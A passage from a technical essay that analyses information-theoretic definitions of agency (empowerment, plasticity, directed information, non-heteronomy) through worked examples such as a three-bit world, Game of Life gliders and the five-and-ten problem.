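I(A[a:b] → O[c:d]) = Σ I(A[a:min(b,i)]; Oᵢ | A[1:a−1], O[1:i−1]), summed over i from max(a,c) to d.

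As before, an action counts towards an observation only if it comes before it. If all the actions come too late, the sum is empty and the result is 0. The formula also conditions on everything before the window, because otherwise an early action that affected both a later action and a later observation would make the later action look influential. The conservation law still holds between windows, with the same conditioning.

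Plasticity is the generalised directed information from observations to actions, and empowerment is the same measure from actions to observations. Either can be defined for one agent in one environment or as a maximum, which is over a set of environments for plasticity and over a set of agents for empowerment.

### The last reading or all of them

Abel and colleagues state in Proposition 4.5 that their definition of empowerment includes both earlier definitions as special cases. This is correct for Capdepuy's trajectory version, but a two-step counterexample shows that it is false for the 2005 version.

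The two measures differ when the first observation copies the first action and the second observation is constant. The 2005 measure uses only the last observation, so it gives 0. The measure in Abel and colleagues, restricted to open-loop agents, uses both observations and gives 1 bit. Abel and colleagues correctly prove that this restricted measure equals the maximum of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; O₁, …, Oₙ), but in the final line of the proof they equate it with the 2005 measure, which is the maximum of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ).

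Trajectory capacity can be much larger than endpoint capacity. On the open grid of 2005, an agent can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives an endpoint capacity of log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. But each of its 3,125 action sequences produces a different series of positions, so its trajectory capacity is log₂ 3,125, or 11.61 bits. For open-loop agents, trajectory capacity is never smaller than endpoint capacity, because the trajectory includes the last observation.

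Narrowing the observation window to the last step doesn't solve the problem either, because generalised directed information conditions on the earlier observations. The table compares the three quantities for an open-loop agent with two actions.

| Two-step case | Last reading only (2005) | Both readings | Last reading, given the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading copies the first action, second is constant | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
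| First action sets a lamp, which then stays as it is | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Unknown wiring, the same for both flicks | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the second row, the first reading is enough to predict the last one, so the actions add no information. In the third row, the first reading reveals the wiring, which makes the second flick informative. The 2005 value can therefore be larger or smaller than the value in the last column.

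Treating the whole action sequence as a single action and its final result as a single observation, as Klyubin and colleagues did, does work, because all three quantities agree when there is only one step. Abel's post also correctly states the 2005 definition, which uses only the last observation. The mistake does not affect the paper's main theorems, which don't use the proposition, but it means that scores from the two definitions can't be compared directly.

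Neither choice is wrong in itself. Endpoint capacity suits an agent that only cares where it ends up, but it does not count the agent's control over a song that ends before the last reading.

### The mirror

The best-known result in Abel and colleagues is that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. The proof is short. An agent takes in observations and puts out actions, and an environment does the reverse, so swapping the names of the action and observation sets turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

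The environment's empowerment is then the influence of its outputs (the agent's observations) on its inputs (the agent's actions), or I(O → A). The agent's plasticity is the same quantity, because it is defined as the influence of the agent's observations on its actions. This equality follows from the definitions alone, and the substantive step is defining the agent and environment as the same type of object.

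An agent therefore has no empowerment in an environment that its actions don't affect, however capable the agent is.

Abel and colleagues illustrate the symmetry between empowerment and plasticity with a game of poker, in which each player is the other's environment. Bob observes Alice's bets, so her empowerment is his plasticity. If Alice has more chips, she can make more different bets, which raises both.

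Suppose Alice has seven chips and Bob has three in a simplified game where a player can bet any whole number of chips. Alice has eight possible bets, counting zero, so she could send up to 3 bits with one bet. Bob has only four possible replies, so her influence on his reply is at most 2 bits. If she loses all but one chip, the limit falls to 1 bit. But if Bob has decided to fold whatever happens, her influence and his plasticity are both 0, however many chips she has.

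A real poker game also has a deck, and the cards can correlate the players' bets. Suppose the deck has one ace and one king, and Alice and Bob are dealt one card each. Each bets only when holding the ace, and Bob ignores what Alice did. Exactly one of them bets each time, so the directed information from her bet to his is 1 bit, although she has no influence on him.

Directed information removes the influence that runs back through the observations, but not a common cause that reaches both sides by another route. The model in Abel and colleagues has no such route, because the two functions share only the history and any randomness in one is independent of the other. We could add the deal as a third variable and condition on it, using the formula in *Directed Information*, and the result would correctly be 0. But we would have to know about the deck, and an embedded agent and its surroundings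 share far more than a deck of cards. Nobody has a list of everything they share.

### A ceiling on the sum

The conservation law also limits how much empowerment and plasticity an agent can have together. Over the same two windows, their sum is the mutual information between the actions and the observations, which can't exceed the entropy of either. The entropy of a sequence can't exceed its length times the logarithm of the number of values each symbol can take.

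The printed theorem puts the ceiling at the smaller of (b − a) log|O| and (d − c) log|A|, where |A| and |O| are the numbers of possible actions and observations. It contains two errors. A window from a to b includes both ends, so it has b − a + 1 steps, not b − a. For a single flick of a working switch, the printed ceiling is 0, but the agent's empowerment is 1 bit.

The formula also pairs each window with the wrong set. Suppose an action has four possible values, and two on-or-off observations then spell out which one the agent chose. The influence is 2 bits. Even with the lengths corrected, the printed version would allow only 1. The correct ceiling for actions a to b and observations c to d is

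min{(b − a + 1) log₂|A|, (d − c + 1) log₂|O|}.

With this correction the argument works, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the paper's statement that an agent's plasticity strictly determines the empowerment it can achieve. The argument only limits the sum of plasticity and empowerment, and the sum can be below that limit. For example, an agent that always does the same thing in a world that never changes has no plasticity and no empowerment.

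To show the trade-off, Abel and colleagues describe a mouse in a corridor of n + 1 rooms, numbered from 0 to n. Each room has a lever and a light. In room i, the lever determines whether the light is on with probability i/n, and otherwise a fair coin flip does. The mouse's control over the light therefore increases from none in room 0 to full control in room n.

The numbers are easy to work out if the lever has two positions, one for on and one for off. (The paper's lever can only be pulled to change the light, and the coin takes over if the mouse leaves it alone. Even room n would then give just 0.32 bits.) The light disagrees with the lever when the coin decides and lands the wrong way, which has probability e = (1 − i/n)/2. The most influence the mouse can have is 1 − H(e) bits per step. What remains, H(e), is news from the coin, and that is the most plasticity the mouse can have. With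 five rooms:

| Room | Chance that the lever decides | Most influence per step | Most plasticity per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 1 bit |
| 1 | 25% | 0.05 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 2 | 50% | 0.19 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 3 | 75% | 0.46 bits | 0.54 bits |
| 4 | 100% | 1 bit | 0 |

The mouse gets the most influence by setting the lever at random and ignoring the light, and the most plasticity by setting the lever to match what the light just did. It can't do both at once. A mouse that sits still in room 0 gets neither influence nor plasticity.

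The ceiling applies to what the agent does, not to what it could do. Over 100 steps with one light to look at, the ceiling is 100 bits. A mouse that stays in room 0 and copies the light has 99 bits of plasticity and no realised influence. But it could have walked to room 4 in four steps and controlled the light for the remaining 96, so its potential empowerment is at least 96 bits, which brings the total to at least 195. A designer who wants an agent that can both learn and steer therefore has more room than the theorem might suggest, as long as the agent doesn't have to do both fully at the same time. Relatedly, Abel and colleagues say that agents may alternate between the two.

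### Deterministic environments and deterministic agents

An environment is deterministic if the history always fixes the next observation. Abel and colleagues find that every agent in such an environment has zero plasticity. The first action fixes the first observation, the first two actions fix the second, and so on, so the agent's past actions determine all its past observations. Given those actions, the observations add no information about the next action, and every term I(Oⁱ⁻¹; Aᵢ | Aⁱ⁻¹) is 0.

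This is because the measure depends on what could have been different. A person finding their way through a maze with fixed walls does look at the walls as they move, but given those moves, the walls could not have looked any other way.

By symmetry, the same result holds for agents. If an agent's policy is deterministic, its past observations fix its next action, so its actions carry no information beyond those observations. Every term I(Aⁱ; Oᵢ | Oⁱ⁻¹) is therefore 0, and so is the agent's realised influence. This holds in every environment, even one where the agent's actions determine everything that happens next.

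For example, an agent observes whether it is dark or light, each with equal probability. If it is dark, the agent switches on a lamp that always works, and otherwise it leaves the lamp off. The mutual information between the switch and the lamp is 1 bit, and moving the switch by hand would change the lamp. But the first observation already determines the agent's action and therefore the lamp's state, so the directed information from the agent's actions to the lamp is 0.

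If the agent does the opposite of what it should one time in ten, its realised influence rises to H(0.1), or 0.47 bits, even though it has become worse at its job. Wilson and colleagues found something similar with their cheese-seeking agent, which scored 0 because it always did the same thing. The lamp agent also scores 0 when it makes no mistakes, even though it behaves differently in the dark and in the light. Realised influence measures how much of the agent's own randomness reaches its sensors.

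All the empowerment of a deterministic agent therefore comes from maximising over random policies, which it does not follow. Every deterministic policy scores 0, so if the maximum ran only over those, the agent's empowerment would be 0 even if it could control a switch perfectly. A robot whose program contains no source of randomness cannot follow a random policy. We have to imagine adding such a source, much as Klyubin and colleagues connected an unlimited source of randomness to the empty shell of an agent in 2008. The imagined agent may now react to what it sees, but the definition still assumes a free choice, which in 2005 was over actions and is now over policies.

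One can defend this by again treating the random policy as a device for scoring what the agent could do. But then feedback gives us no new evidence about whether the alternatives are open to the agent, and we have to establish that separately.

It also matters whose uncertainty the probabilities describe. Abel and colleagues mention an agent that can remember only five observations. By the seventh step it has forgotten some of its history, and a deterministic environment may look random to it. Similarly, an observer who doesn't know the contents of a robot's memory may have to describe its deterministic program with probabilities. The observer then attributes realised influence to the robot that would disappear from the description if the observer read the code.

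Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, found the same zero when studying plasticity. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a situation as an immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next situation, and a computer can solve it by repeated updating. Their reward is the information the next state gives about the next action to someone who already knows the current state and action. They proved that the updating converges and that some deterministic policy always achieves the maximum.

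In a test world with two states and two actions, the resulting policy reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment, as the argument above predicts for any deterministic policy. In a larger world, the agent could cross a bridge to a room where it could move freely or to one where every action took it to a random place, and it chose the random room. An agent built to maximise plasticity alone would apparently seek out noise even when there is nothing to learn from it. Lucas and Precup call the work preliminary and note that their reward does not match directed information exactly, since policies with the same value could differ in total plasticity.

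### Which side is the agent?

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero, meaning that its environment influences it and it influences its environment. This can't be a complete definition, because it makes every agent's environment an agent too. The mouse's plasticity is the corridor's empowerment, and vice versa, so if the mouse meets both conditions, the corridor does too.

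That is welcome in poker, where the environment is another player, but hard to accept for a corridor with levers. To rule out the corridor, we would need something beyond the exchange of symbols, such as goals or a reason for drawing the boundary around the mouse. Both definitions also take the interface as given, just as Alexei is given his controller.

Moving the boundary changes realised influence, just as it changed the capacity of Emmy's switch. Suppose the agent with the lamp always makes the right decision, and its one-in-ten errors come from a trembling finger. If the boundary includes the finger, the agent's actions are partly random and its realised influence is 0.47 bits. If the boundary includes only the brain, the trembling is noise in the environment, so the agent is deterministic and its realised influence is 0.

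## Actions inside a closed system whose laws fix everything, 2008 to 2020

Even with feedback, empowerment assumes the policy can be chosen freely, as though it were not part of the world. In a closed system, one rule governs everything, including the agent, and the policy is part of that rule. The agent could act differently only if the rule were broken or the world had started in a different state.

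Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, describes a puzzle about how an agent can make anything happen. If the laws of physics determine everything that happens, then the agent does not make any of it happen. Probabilistic laws also leave nothing for the agent to add. Yet Biehl remarks that regions of space without humans or other agents are usually far less dangerous than regions with them, even though the laws are the same in both.

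### A world of three bits

The puzzle is easier to handle in a world small enough to write out in full. Suppose it has a brain b, a motor m and an outside world w, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step all three change at once:

b′ = w, m′ = b, w′ = w XOR m.

XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. So the brain copies the world, the motor copies the brain, and the motor flips the world whenever it is 1. One run goes like this:

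| Step | b | m | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After seven steps the run returns to the first row and repeats. Anyone who knows the first row can work out all the others, so the motor's values are never uncertain. A variable with no uncertainty can't carry information, so the motor's influence on w is 0 bits.

Klyubin and colleagues would cut the arrow from b to m and set m from outside at every step. Each choice of m then determines the next value of w. The readings w₁, w₂ and w₃ can form any of eight sequences, which gives a capacity of 3 bits. The last reading alone can take only two values, so the capacity to w₃ is 1 bit. But these figures describe a different system, in which the law m′ = b no longer holds.

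A gentler method is to set the agent's state once, at the start, and then let all three laws run. Biehl finds support for this in a 2012 paper by Orseau and Ring, who argued that a realistic environment can overwrite an agent's memory, so that agent and environment share one memory. The only choice left is then the initial condition, and Biehl agrees with them about that. In the three-bit world the readings depend on the start as follows:

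- w₁ = w₀ XOR m₀
- w₂ = w₀ XOR m₀ XOR b₀
- w₃ = m₀ XOR b₀

If the agent is the motor alone, we can change only m₀. Changing it flips all three readings together, so there are two possible sequences and the influence is 1 bit. If the agent is the brain and the motor, there are four sequences and 2 bits. If the agent is the whole system, there are eight sequences and 3 bits.

| What we set | Influence on w₁ to w₃ | Influence on w₃ alone |
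|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| m, at every step | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| m, at the start | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| b and m, at the start | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| b, m and w, at the start | 3 bits | 1 bit |

The last row matches the 2005 figure, but only because the agent has swallowed the thing it was supposed to influence.

Setting the start also creates a problem if the world already has a past. The three laws also run backwards. The previous w is the present b, the previous b is the present m, and the previous m is w XOR b. If m were different now, b would have been different one step ago and w two steps ago. We can let the laws fail for one instant, or we can keep them and accept that a different action requires a different past.

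### A limit set by the agent's own states

With the laws left intact, there is a general limit on what an agent can send. Let X be the agent's state at the start, with K possible values, and hold everything else at the start fixed and known. Let S be any later reading, or any series of them. Then

I(X;S) = H(X) − H(X|S) ≤ H(X) ≤ log₂ K.

The amount of information the agent can send is at most the logarithm of its number of internal states, however long we wait and however many readings we take. Noise in the laws can only reduce that amount.

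The 2005 measure has no such limit. On the open grid it is log₂(2n² + 2n + 1), where n is the number of steps, so it keeps growing as n increases. If an embedded agent's internal state determines which of the 61 cells it reaches in five steps, the agent needs at least 61 internal states, or about 6 bits of memory. To be able to produce all 3,125 five-step action sequences, it would need 3,125 states.

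This limit seriously reduces trajectory capacity over long periods but barely affects endpoint capacity in a simple grid. Suppose a robot on the grid has five actions and a kilobyte of memory (8,192 bits), and nothing else inside it varies. If we count whole trajectories, its capacity under free actions grows by 2.32 bits per step and exceeds its memory after about 3,500 steps. If we count only the final position, its capacity after a million steps is about 41 bits, well within its memory.

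An agent with little memory can still behave in many different ways if its environment supplies the variety. For example, a robot with a single bit of memory could follow instructions from a long random tape lying in its path. For any given tape, changing the robot's bit gives at most two different histories.

The same reasoning applies to the "unlimited source of randomness" with which Klyubin and colleagues replaced the controller. A finite agent can't contain one if the laws are deterministic, because any supply of random bits it carries is part of its starting state and eventually runs out. If the laws generate a new random bit in the motor at every step, the supply never runs out, but we then have to decide whether those bits count as the agent's actions.

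### When the motor always matches the world

Intervening on the start can also give a different result from observing runs. Suppose m equals w in every start that actually occurs. Then w₁ is always 0, since w XOR w is 0. An observer who collects thousands of runs finds that m carries no information about w₁, whether or not they take w into account. But if we set m by hand and leave w alone, w₁ changes with m, and the influence is 1 bit for someone who knows w. The observer's records contain no cases where m and w differ, so the entries for those cases in the action channel's table have to come from the laws.

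It would be odd to conclude that this motor does nothing. In *Semantic information, agency, & physics* (2018), Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose a theory that applies well to such cases. They define semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing. To find out which information is necessary, they intervene by scrambling the correlations between system and environment, then check whether the system can still keep itself in a low-entropy state.

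Suppose the three-bit agent survives a step only if w ends up at 0. With the correlation, it always survives. If we scramble the correlation, so that m and w are each still 1 half the time but vary independently, it survives only half the time. The agent's guaranteed survival therefore depends on the one bit of information that m shares with w, even though the information observed from m to w₁ is 0. That figure is 0 because the agent's perfect control keeps w₁ from varying, much as with the agent that always found the cheese.

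### Gliders

In the three-bit world we could declare that b and m are the agent, but things that look like agents seldom stay in the same variables for long. A standard example is the glider in the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that are on or off. An off cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and an on cell stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on. This rule is deterministic and the same for every cell. A glider is a small pattern that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

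Randall Beer studied gliders as a minimal model of a living thing in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014). Of the 512 possible patterns in a 3 × 3 block, 16 are gliders. They come in two shapes, each with four orientations and two mirror images. Beer counts the off cells around the block as part of the glider, because it can't survive without them. Another 24 cells surround this boundary, and Beer tried all 16,777,216 combinations of their values on both shapes. One shape dies in 99.57% of cases and the other in 99.87%. At least one shape can survive in 93,788 of the combinations, which fall into six classes according to what they do to the glider. Some leave it on course, and others turn it or send it back the way it came.

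Beer notes that an observer would interpret a sequence of such changes as actions, such as turning left, although the glider's present state and its surroundings together fully determine each turn. Beer measured information flowing from the surroundings to the glider, the direction that Abel and colleagues later called plasticity. A glider's configuration can hold at most log₂ 16, or 4 bits, of information about what has happened to it. Because of the limit on internal states, a glider in a given place could also send at most 4 bits to the rest of the grid if we set its configuration.

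The 2014 study imposed perturbations on the glider from outside, in any order that it could survive. In a closed grid, the surroundings follow the same rule and react to the glider, so only some of those orders can occur. *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) accounts for this in Life worlds small enough to analyse completely. It derives every possible "glider life" from the constraints that glider and surroundings place on each other, and finds where those lives sit in the graph of all states of the whole world. The step from the first study to the second resembles the step from setting m at every moment to setting the start once, because fewer histories are possible when both sides must follow the law.

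### Why a fixed set of variables can't capture an agent

The usual perception-action loop represents the agent by a variable Mₜ, such as its memory at time t. Biehl objects that this excludes gliders, on the principle that a definition of agents must not rule out anything that some agent does. For example, if any agent is green, a definition on which all agents are blue is wrong.

A set of variables can follow a glider within a single history. A glider consists of several cells, and after a few steps it may occupy none of the cells it started in, but the set can include several cells and list different ones at different times. However, the list is the same in every history, so if a glider travels left in one history, travels right in another, and never forms in a third, the list can follow it in at most one.

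*Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns* (Biehl and Polani, 2017) therefore treats possible agents as patterns. A pattern consists of particular values in particular cells at particular times, such as a glider's whole path. Because a pattern can end, this also removes an awkward feature of the 2005 model, which kept a mouse's actuator variable in the formula after the mouse had died.

In exchange, someone has to say which patterns count as things. Half a glider together with a distant block is a pattern too. Biehl and Polani leave this open and allow any choice, which they call an entity set. (More principled ways to draw the boundary came later.) In the thesis, Biehl suggests choosing the patterns in which every part makes the rest more probable. A soap bubble qualifies, because half a soap bubble lasts only a split second. In symbols, for every way of cutting a pattern x into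 parts x₁, x₂ and so on,

p(x) > p(x₁) × p(x₂) × …

Biehl tested the criterion on two worlds, each with two variables and three time steps. It picked out patterns that act, though Biehl thought one of the actions cast doubt on the idea behind the construction. Checking every way of dividing up a pattern is infeasible for large systems without heavy approximation, so we don't know which patterns the criterion would select in a world that contains anything like an animal.

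### Four conditions for an action

A pattern already contains everything the glider ever did, so it includes nothing the glider could have done instead. Biehl and Polani address this by comparing histories, and they decide which comparisons to allow by considering when people call something an action. Nobody calls a sunrise an action, because its mechanism is well understood. Biehl points out that people once attributed lightning to Zeus and stopped when they understood it better. The events people still call actions happen in bodies and brains, whose workings are hidden from us or too complicated to follow.

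That would make actions depend on who is watching. To avoid this, Biehl and Polani look for events that no observer inside the system could predict. Any such observer is part of the environment. If the environment is exactly the same in two histories, then every observer is in the same state in both, and none of them can tell which history they are in. An entity x performs an action at time t if there is another entity y that meets four conditions:

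1. y occurs in a different history, which also has a probability above zero.
2. At time t, x and y occupy the same cells.
3. At time t, everything outside those cells is the same in both histories.
4. At time t + 1, x and y differ.

Two gliders from Biehl's thesis show how this works. Filled circles are cells that are on.

| Glider A | Glider B |
|---|---|
| ○ ● ○ | ○ ● ○ |
| ○ ○ ● | ○ ● ● |
| ● ● ● | ● ○ ● |

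Gliders A and B differ only in the centre cell and the one below it, and both need the same ring of off cells around them. Their surroundings are therefore identical when either is placed in the same position on an otherwise empty grid. Glider A then travels down and to the right, and glider B up and to the right. They already differ one step later, so both perform an action, in a world without randomness.

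Biehl and Polani distinguish actions by how the two entities differ afterwards. In a value action, the entities still occupy the same cells but with different contents. In an extent action, they occupy different cells, as the two gliders do after A moves down a row and B doesn't. An agent modelled as a fixed variable Mₜ can perform only value actions. Biehl and Polani ask, without answering, whether agents that can also perform extent actions are more capable.

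The definition supplies alternatives without suspending any law, which the 2005 definition could not do. But its four conditions don't require A and B to share a past or to be the same glider in any sense. The conditions therefore establish that a different glider in A's place would have gone up, not that A itself could have. In a deterministic world with A's exact configuration, A could not have gone up.

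### Actions and autonomy

For agents that do fit the perception-action loop, Biehl and Polani obtain a precise result. Let Mₜ be the agent's state and Eₜ the state of its environment. Then an action is possible at time t exactly when

H(Mₜ₊₁|Eₜ) > 0.

The proof is short. If there is an action, two different next states are possible in the same environment, so someone who knows the environment is still uncertain about the agent's next state. Conversely, if there is such uncertainty, some environment allows two next states, and the histories that contain them meet the four conditions. If a given environment allows n next states, the uncertainty is at most log₂ n bits.

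Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost had already introduced this quantity under the name "non-heteronomy" in *Autonomy* (2008), which proposes a way to measure how far a system governs itself. A system is heteronomous if its environment determines what it does next.

The three-bit world is a good test, because it is deterministic. If all eight starts are equally likely, the results are:

| Agent | H(Mₜ₊₁\|Eₜ) | Influence on w₁ to w₃ if we set its start |
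|---|---|---|
| m | 0 | 1 bit |
| b and m | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| b, m and w | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The motor on its own never acts, because it copies b, which is part of its environment, yet setting the motor changes the world. Conversely, Biehl notes that a value action may leave the environment entirely unaffected, as when a coin turns over inside a sealed box. So an agent can have either actions or influence without having the other. Non-heteronomy depends on whether anything outside the agent already settles what it will do, while empowerment depends on what would follow if it did something else. To call a system an agent in control, we would need to show both non-heteronomy and empowerment.

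The figures in the middle column also depend on which starting states are possible. If the world can start in only one state, there is only one history, no second entity exists to compare with, and nothing ever acts. Deterministic laws therefore produce actions in this sense only if there is a range of possible starting states, and whoever builds the model chooses that range. For example, if b, m and w are always equal at the start, the agent made of b and m has no first action, although setting its state would still give 2 bits.

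After the first step, someone who remembers the last two values of w can predict the agent completely, because the next b is the present w and the next m is the w of one step earlier. The agent still acts by Biehl and Polani's standard, since any observer would have to fit inside the environment, which is a single bit and has no room for a memory. If we condition on the environment's history instead of its present state, the 1 bit in the table falls to 0. Biehl and Polani mention that one can extend their definition to longer stretches of time by requiring the environment to match throughout. In this world, that extension removes every action after the first step.

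### Randomness and self-determination

A truly random event is unpredictable to everyone, so by the reasoning above it should count as an action. If the agent's next state is drawn uniformly at random from all its possible states, independently of the past, H(Mₜ₊₁|Eₜ) reaches its maximum, log₂ of the number of states. Biehl and Polani admit that this is counterintuitive, and they rely on the choice of entity set, or a future definition of goals, to rule such events out. Biehl's suggested entity set would help, since a random event doesn't make the rest of a pattern any more probable.

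The full measure that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed deals with the problem more directly. It is the information that the system's present state gives about its next state, once we know the environment. With only the present environment taken into account, it is

I(Mₜ; Mₜ₊₁|Eₜ) = H(Mₜ₊₁|Eₜ) − H(Mₜ₊₁|Mₜ, Eₜ).

The first term is non-heteronomy. The second is the uncertainty that remains once we know the agent's own state, and subtracting it removes pure chance. A coin that flips at random scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits, while the agent made of b and m scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The measure counts only what a system carries over from its own past. This fits with *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009), which later reported a close relationship between autonomy and memory.

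Deterministic agents therefore score well on this measure, although a deterministic policy has no realised influence in Abel and colleagues' framework. The two results are compatible because the agent here has an internal state that is hidden from the environment.

According to Bertschinger and colleagues, the measure works well if the system can't influence its environment. If the system has full control of its environment, the environment's history is largely the system's own work, and taking that history as given hides the system's contribution, so they drop the environment from the formula. Most agents fall between these extremes. In the three-bit world, the motor eventually copies a value of w that an earlier motor state helped to produce, so one can attribute the copied value to either the system or the environment. They also offer a causal version of the measure that resolves this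 ambiguity if we know how the parts interact.

Even the causal version has trouble with what Bertschinger and colleagues call synergy, where system and environment produce an effect only in combination. For example, suppose w is the system, b and m are its environment, and the next value of w is w XOR m. The present w accounts for all of the next value, or 1 bit, if m is known, and none of it if m is unknown. The same is true of m with the roles reversed. There is no fact about how much of the result is due to w and how much to m, which is a problem for anyone who wants to divide control between an agent and its world. Bertschinger and colleagues began by assuming a known boundary between system and environment, but their examples led them to question that assumption.

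### Ignoring some of the links

The physicist Carlo Rovelli argues in *Agency in Physics* (2020) that agency is a feature of how we describe events. Every description has to start somewhere, and the agent is where we stop tracing causes. A gas gets warmer when a person compresses it, and a mass of air gets warmer when wind pushes it down a mountainside. A theory of gases leaves out what moved the person or the wind, so in that theory both are equally agents.

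Rovelli distinguishes several kinds of agent by why we ignore their causes. A meteorite that strikes the Moon is an "external" agent, because someone who studies the Moon's surface has no interest in where it came from. A computer that controls a door is an "internal" agent, and we could work out its reasons if we wanted to. "Random" agents follow laws that involve real chance. A person who decides whether to open a door is an "independent" agent, because their inner workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. Rovelli also names "supernatural" agents, which would obey no law, and sets them aside.

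This gives the 2005 definition a reasonable interpretation. The arrow from sensor to action is missing because the description stops there, and the actions may still have causes. When we set m from outside, we are leaving m′ = b out of the description.

Rovelli also explains how the future can look open in a deterministic world. He separates the macroscopic variables we track from the microscopic ones we don't. Many microscopic histories fit the same macroscopic past, and they may lead to different macroscopic futures. When an independent agent chooses among N alternatives, the macroscopic account has N branches, but each microscopic history follows just one.

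In the three-bit world, suppose we track w and ignore b and m. If w₀ is 1, w₁ could be 0 or 1, and whichever it is, w₂ could also be 0 or 1. After that, earlier readings determine each new one, with w₃ = w₂ XOR w₀, w₄ = w₃ XOR w₁, and so on. The future looks open for only two steps, and those two readings reveal the 2 bits that b and m held at the start, so the observer then knows everything the description left out. A human brain leaves out so much that no observer would ever reach that point.

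Rovelli's branches also share their macroscopic past, which makes the alternative past less of a problem. If someone had chosen differently, earlier events would have had to differ too, but perhaps only in microscopic details that nobody had recorded. This doesn't work for long in the three-bit world, which is so small that a different m now means a different w two steps ago.

Microscopic laws work equally well in both directions of time, so they don't by themselves explain why choices affect the future and not the past. Rovelli attributes this difference to the growth of entropy, which a simple model illustrates. A warm body, the agent, occasionally touches one of N parts of a cooler world. Heat flows into that part, which stays warmer than the others for a while. Anyone who checks which of the N parts is warmer learns log₂ N bits, or 3 bits if there are eight parts. Rovelli argues that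 this information has to come from somewhere, so it must be smaller than the increase in entropy, measured in the same units. If the body and the world had the same temperature, entropy would not increase and there would be no choice.

The log₂ N bits in Rovelli's model measure what an observer could not have predicted, as with Biehl and Polani's random events. They don't measure empowerment, because the part that receives the heat is random and nothing inside the warm body determines it. Empowerment would require a variable in the body that we could set to direct the heat to one part or another, and the model has none. The limit therefore applies to how much information a choice creates and doesn't measure the chooser's control.

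The amount of information a choice creates also depends on the observer. Rovelli says that a chess computer's choice of move produces no entropy, because the move follows from its program, which is part of the macroscopic description. To someone who can't reconstruct the program, the same computer is an independent agent whose choices create information. Empowerment doesn't depend on the observer once the action variable and the sensor are chosen, but Rovelli's account doesn't help us choose them. Under his account, we can cut the chain of causes at the brain, the nerve or the finger, and a meteorite counts as an agent just as the person at the door does.

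## Agents that must predict their own actions, 2018 to 2025

An outside observer of the three-bit world can set the motor by hand and see what follows. A robot estimating its own empowerment can't experiment from outside its world. It has to fill in the table for its action channel using a model of the world, which includes the robot itself. Wilson and colleagues call the result subjective empowerment because the table holds the agent's beliefs about what its actions do. If the model covers everything, it also predicts what the robot will do, and a model that predicts this well gives little information about the actions the robot won't take.

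### The five-and-ten problem

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant show the difficulty with a very easy choice. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Suppose it knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the five. To check whether this is a mistake, it has to ask what would happen if it took the ten. The usual method is to condition on the action:

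P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If the agent is certain not to take action A, then P(A) and P(A and B) are both 0, and the formula gives 0/0.

The same fraction appears in the capacity formula, because each row of the table p(y|x) is a conditional probability. The maximum over p(x) can't be calculated without a row for every x. An agent that is certain it will push a switch up can fill in the row for "up" but not the row for "down". If it drops the missing row, only one action is left and its empowerment is 0, however well the switch works. Demski and Garrabrant write about expected utility and don't discuss empowerment, so applying their examples to capacity, here and below, is an inference. It is a small one, because both calculations start from the same conditional probabilities.

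An agent can also reason by proof and avoid probabilities altogether. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent has its own source code and that of a universe that pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for a proof that taking the five yields some amount x and taking the ten yields some smaller amount y. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. One would expect it to find no such proof. But if it searches for long enough, it always takes the five, for the following reason:

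1. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0".
2. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes the five.
3. The first half of P is then true. So is the second half, because the agent doesn't take the ten, and in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove that it would.
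5. Löb's theorem states that a system which can prove this about P can also prove P. So the agent proves P and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Thinking for longer doesn't help the agent, because its bad prediction about the ten stops it from taking the ten and seeing what it yields. Searching for short proofs first helps in this simple universe, where it is easy to prove that taking the ten yields 10, but in a universe that is harder to predict, the shortest proof may be spurious.

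A reader of the online version of *Embedded Agency* asked whether a weaker logic, in which false statements don't imply everything, would solve the problem. Such a logic would block step 3, but the agent would still need another way to work out what taking the ten would yield.

The capacity can be correct even when a row is spurious. Under P, the two actions have different results, 5 and 0, so the capacity is 1 bit, which is the correct value. But once it is provable that the agent takes the five, every statement that begins "if the agent takes the ten" is provable too, including the statement that it gets 5. If the row for taking the ten uses that result instead, both actions have the same result and the capacity is 0. Proof alone gives the agent no reason to prefer one row to the other.

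### What exploration repairs

Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent which is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can have the usual trouble within that 95%. This is their answer to the objection that no real agent is certain of its own actions. One reader raised a version of that objection, saying that Emmy could hardly know her source code perfectly and that such certainty would be dogmatic.

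An agent's uncertainty about its own action also makes the missing row of the table well defined, but the row still isn't sensible. In their example, a robot almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and many other bad consequences would follow. When the robot conditions on going right, it therefore predicts what a damaged robot would bring about. A table with this row would understate what the healthy robot can do.

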